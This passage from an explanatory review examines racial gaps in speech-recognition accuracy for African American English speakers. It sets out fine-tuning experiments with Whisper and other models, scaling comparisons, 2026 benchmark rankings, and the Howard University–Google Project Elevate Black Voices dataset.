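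The model trained only on southern AAVE had the narrowest gap, partly because its transcripts of mainstream speakers got worse. It was less accurate for both groups than the model trained on both sources, so a company that ranked the models by the gap alone would pick the less accurate one.

The experiment is the best evidence that unfamiliar speech causes part of the gap. The extra training data came from the same product as the test recordings, so the model did not have to adapt to a new kind of audio. The error rate on mainstream speech did not fall, so the gain on AAVE is unlikely to come only from training on more voice searches. When the team scored only two- and three-word phrases that occurred in both groups, the WER on AAVE fell from 0.021 to 0.018 and the mainstream WER rose from 0.012 to 0.013. Garg and colleagues conclude that the model got better at recognizing sounds, not only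 at predicting words. They also found that it fixed errors in words with consonant clusters and altered vowels, such as "car", which it had previously transcribed as "cough".

About three-fifths of the difference remained. The improvement was smaller on AAVE from the large cities, where the word error rate fell from 0.066 to 0.064. The rate for mainstream English rose from 0.043 to 0.044, and the relative gap shrank from 53% to 45%.

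The larger recogniser's transcripts may have limited the improvement. If the larger recogniser wrote "he's a pastor" for "he a pastor", the smaller one learned to do the same. Human transcripts might not have solved the problem. When Dheram and colleagues had three people transcribe each recording, all three disagreed on 26% of recordings from the worst-served areas and on 17% of the rest.

A more serious weakness is that the classifier also chose the test recordings. It detected 95% of the AAVE in a checked set of 100 recordings, but only 37% in a checked set of 200 and 31% in a larger set. The results therefore describe the AAVE that the classifier can detect, which is probably the kind closest to its training examples. Recognition may have improved less for speakers it missed. Garg and colleagues recommend testing on speech that the classifier has not selected.

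An Amazon experiment suggests that more data is not the only way to reduce the gap. Dheram and colleagues raised the worst-served areas' share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%, which reduced the relative gap from 56% to 46%. Giving the model a group label for each recording, without changing the data mix, reduced the gap further, to 39%. Doing both gave 40%. All three changes raised other users' error rate by 1.6% in relative terms. The model had evidently already learned something about the smaller group's speech but needed the labels to apply it. The paper does not name the group, so the experiment does not show whether the same is true of AAVE.

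### Whisper after training on CORAAL

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 on about 75,000 utterances, half of their CORAAL collection. The average WER on held-out AAVE utterances fell from 0.34 to 0.27. The experiment included no white speakers, so it could not measure whether the gap narrowed.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning AAVE. The researchers froze the part of Whisper that represents sound and trained only the part that writes the text. That part could have learned to correct "tes" to "test", or to keep fillers and repeated words as CORAAL's transcribers do. Li and colleagues divided the corpus by utterance, so the model may have trained on other speech from the people in the test.

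Another result suggests that recording quality matters. Even after fine-tuning, Whisper did considerably worse on the three sets with tape recordings or no microphone for the interviewee than on the other four. If unfamiliar dialect had caused those sets' extra errors, training on speech from the same communities should have reduced the difference. This evidence is weaker because the part of the model that processes sound, which would have had to adapt to the hiss, was frozen during fine-tuning.

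Fine-tuning raised Whisper's WER on the Princeville documentary from 0.29 to 0.82. The film's speakers come from a town whose interviews were in the training data, so a model that had learned the town's dialect should have done better. The fine-tuned model more likely learned something peculiar to CORAAL, such as the transcribers' habits or the length of the clips. The team had expected an improvement and did not find the cause. They conclude that fine-tuning alone can't make a recogniser robust to the variety within AAVE.

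### Tutors who trained the same model

Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) included a white comparison group, which Li and colleagues lacked. In *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, they studied recent college graduates who taught mathematics online to ninth-grade students. They matched 6,286 utterances from 18 Black tutors with the same number from 16 white tutors on personal pronouns, graduation year (as a stand-in for age), length and signal-to-noise ratio. Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 0.48 for the Black tutors and 0.39 for the white tutors.

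The team also improved on the 2020 test of identical phrases, which had left open whether AAVE grammar next to a phrase caused errors inside it. They cut each shared phrase out of its recording and had Whisper transcribe it alone. The WER was 0.58 for Black tutors and 0.52 for white tutors. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to sound, and the results show that sound contributes. But the gap was smaller on isolated phrases, where Black tutors had 12% more errors, than on whole utterances, where they had 23% more, so the surrounding words may have contributed as well.

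To reduce the gap, Ezema and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on about 8,000 utterances from each group. They kept the test utterances out of the training data, but some speakers may appear in both sets.

| Measure | Black tutors, before | White tutors, before | Black tutors, after | White tutors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Share of words left out | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.044 |

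After fine-tuning, the difference in WER between Black and white tutors fell from 0.12 to 0.07, and the relative gap from 37% to 26%. However, the evidence that Black tutors benefited more is weak. In the team's statistical model, which used a version of the error rate that cannot exceed 1, the overall improvement did not differ significantly by race. The system left out fewer words for both groups, and the difference between them was no longer significant, but it still left out about 36% more words for Black tutors than for white tutors, almost exactly as before.

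Unfamiliarity could still explain the remaining gap, because the model was trained on so little of the Black tutors' speech. At the tutors' average of 3.4 seconds per utterance, it was trained on less than eight hours of that speech, after 680,000 hours of other audio. The study also does not link the gap to AAVE, because the researchers did not count dialect features. College graduates teaching mathematics may use few of them, and if so, something other than dialect density must explain the gap among these tutors.

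Fine-tuning made more difference to the analysis of the transcripts than to their error rates. The tutoring organisation uses software to detect good teaching practices in the transcripts, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. With human transcripts, the software found these practices in 26% of Black tutors' utterances and 22% of white tutors'. With Whisper's transcripts, it found them in 20% for both groups, so recognition errors had removed the difference. Fine-tuning raised the software's accuracy score for Black tutors from 0.51 to 0.58, while the score for white tutors stayed at 0.54. The Black tutors' transcripts still contained more errors.

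### Whether scale closes the gap

Many developers hope to avoid targeted training by using more data of every kind. Chang and colleagues compared four self-supervised models with a baseline and showed that this approach can lower errors on AAVE while widening the accuracy gap.

| | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Difference | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.748 | 0.653 | 0.095 | 15% |
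| Average of four pre-trained models | 0.443 | 0.318 | 0.125 | 39% |

Recognition improved a great deal for both groups, and slightly more for white speakers. Some of the widening in the relative gap is expected when a very poor recogniser improves, because the ratio between two groups' error rates can't be large when the system gets most words wrong for everyone. But the absolute difference also grew.

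The content of the extra data seems to matter. WavLM, which was trained partly on podcasts and YouTube videos, had the smallest gap of the four models, less than half as large as those of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which were trained mostly on audiobooks. Chang and colleagues suggest that YouTube may contain AAVE, but nobody has measured how much AAVE was in WavLM's training data, and the models differ in other ways.

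Google trained its Universal Speech Model on far more YouTube audio, using 12 million untranscribed hours in over 300 languages and then a much smaller amount with transcripts (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023, *Google USM*). It used CORAAL only for testing. Chang and colleagues give the model's WER on CORAAL as 0.112 and argue that this shows the bias is "not insurmountable". According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI reported 0.196 for Whisper, although the two companies may have prepared the transcripts differently.

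A word error rate of 0.112 is an improvement for AAVE speakers, but the size of the gap is unknown because Zhang and colleagues did not test the model on comparable interviews with white speakers. If the 2020 ratio of 1.8 still held, white speakers would have an error rate of about 0.06. The result also does not show why the model improved. Twelve million hours of YouTube would have exposed it to more AAVE, but also to more noise, cheap microphones and casual conversation.

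The broadest test of progress over time, which Mojarad and Tang cite, did not include AAVE. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets. In each dataset, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The accents belonged to people who spoke English as a second language, such as Vietnamese and Korean speakers, and to people from Britain and Ireland.

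The average gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.26, and it narrowed significantly with release date in only two of the eight datasets. In one of those two, which compares Irish with southern British English, the gap widened again with the newest systems. The largest increase in WER between consecutive releases was 0.65, on one accent.

These results are a reason not to assume that newer systems will fix the problem, but they are weak evidence that the gap for AAVE has stayed the same. With 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a modest improvement could go undetected. Newer systems are also not always larger or designed mainly for English. The setback of 0.65 came with a Meta model designed to cover many more languages.

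Metzger and colleagues identify a plausible reason for uneven progress. The technical reports for these systems describe 61 evaluations, only 12 of which considered accent diversity. Developers always test on mainstream American English, so they notice when a new model gets worse at it, but they may miss a decline in another variety.

### Current systems on AAVE speech

CORAAL now appears in one of the field's main rankings. Srivastav and colleagues compared 86 systems as of March 2026, and their test of long recordings combines CORAAL with two sets of company earnings calls and a set of TED talks. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

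| System | Average WER on long recordings |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 0.073 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 0.083 |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 0.097 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.112 |

The best system makes about a third fewer errors than Whisper large-v3. But the published results average CORAAL with three other sets, which can hide a poor score on CORAAL. If a system with an average WER of 0.073 scored 0.05 on each of the other sets, which are earnings calls and talks, its WER on CORAAL would be about 0.14. Software also removes fillers before scoring, so the scores look better than Li and colleagues' results for the same interviews.

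Even a separate CORAAL score would not measure the gap, because the ranking contains no comparable interviews with white speakers. Executives on earnings calls and TED speakers are more prepared than people chatting to a linguist. Ranking systems by their average can also hide lower accuracy on particular varieties. In Metzger and colleagues' tests on English with Cantonese and Nkore (Ugandan) accents, Canary-Qwen, which ranks fourth on short recordings, made 7 to 10 more errors per 100 words than earlier versions of Whisper.

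Comparisons of Black and white speakers have not kept up with these releases, and the most recent ones mainly tested versions of Whisper. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap remains in the most accurate systems of 2026, but given their low overall error rates, the absolute difference is probably smaller than the 0.16 reported in 2020.

### The Howard University and Google dataset

A newer dataset may allow a better test of training on more AAVE. In September 2023, Google and Howard University, a historically Black university, announced Project Elevate Black Voices, which set out to record AAVE speakers who were not adjusting their speech for a machine. Google's contributions included funding, data collection equipment and user research, Heldreth writes. Howard recruited the participants, managed the transcription companies and kept ownership of the recordings.

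Howard University released the first version of the dataset in June 2025, with 600 hours of speech from 32 states. The team held events in several cities where local Black panelists discussed technology and Black culture, then invited the audience to record themselves over three weeks. Experts on AAVE from Howard worked with the transcribers, who should therefore "correct" fewer sentences to mainstream grammar.

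The dataset is nearly four times as long as CORAAL, which has about 160 hours, and covers many more places. It is still tiny compared with Whisper's training data, so engineers would use it to fine-tune or test a recogniser rather than to train one from scratch. Howard at first gave access only to researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, while Google may also use the data in its own products. Neither institution's announcement includes error rates from before and after training on the data.

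Researchers could use these recordings to run the control that the earlier experiments lack, by fine-tuning one copy of a recogniser on the Howard speech and another on the same number of hours of mainstream speech that volunteers recorded in the same way. Testing both copies on Black and white speakers from the same towns would show how much of the gap closes because the training speech is AAVE. Adding tape hiss to some of the test recordings would show how much of that benefit remains when the audio is poor.
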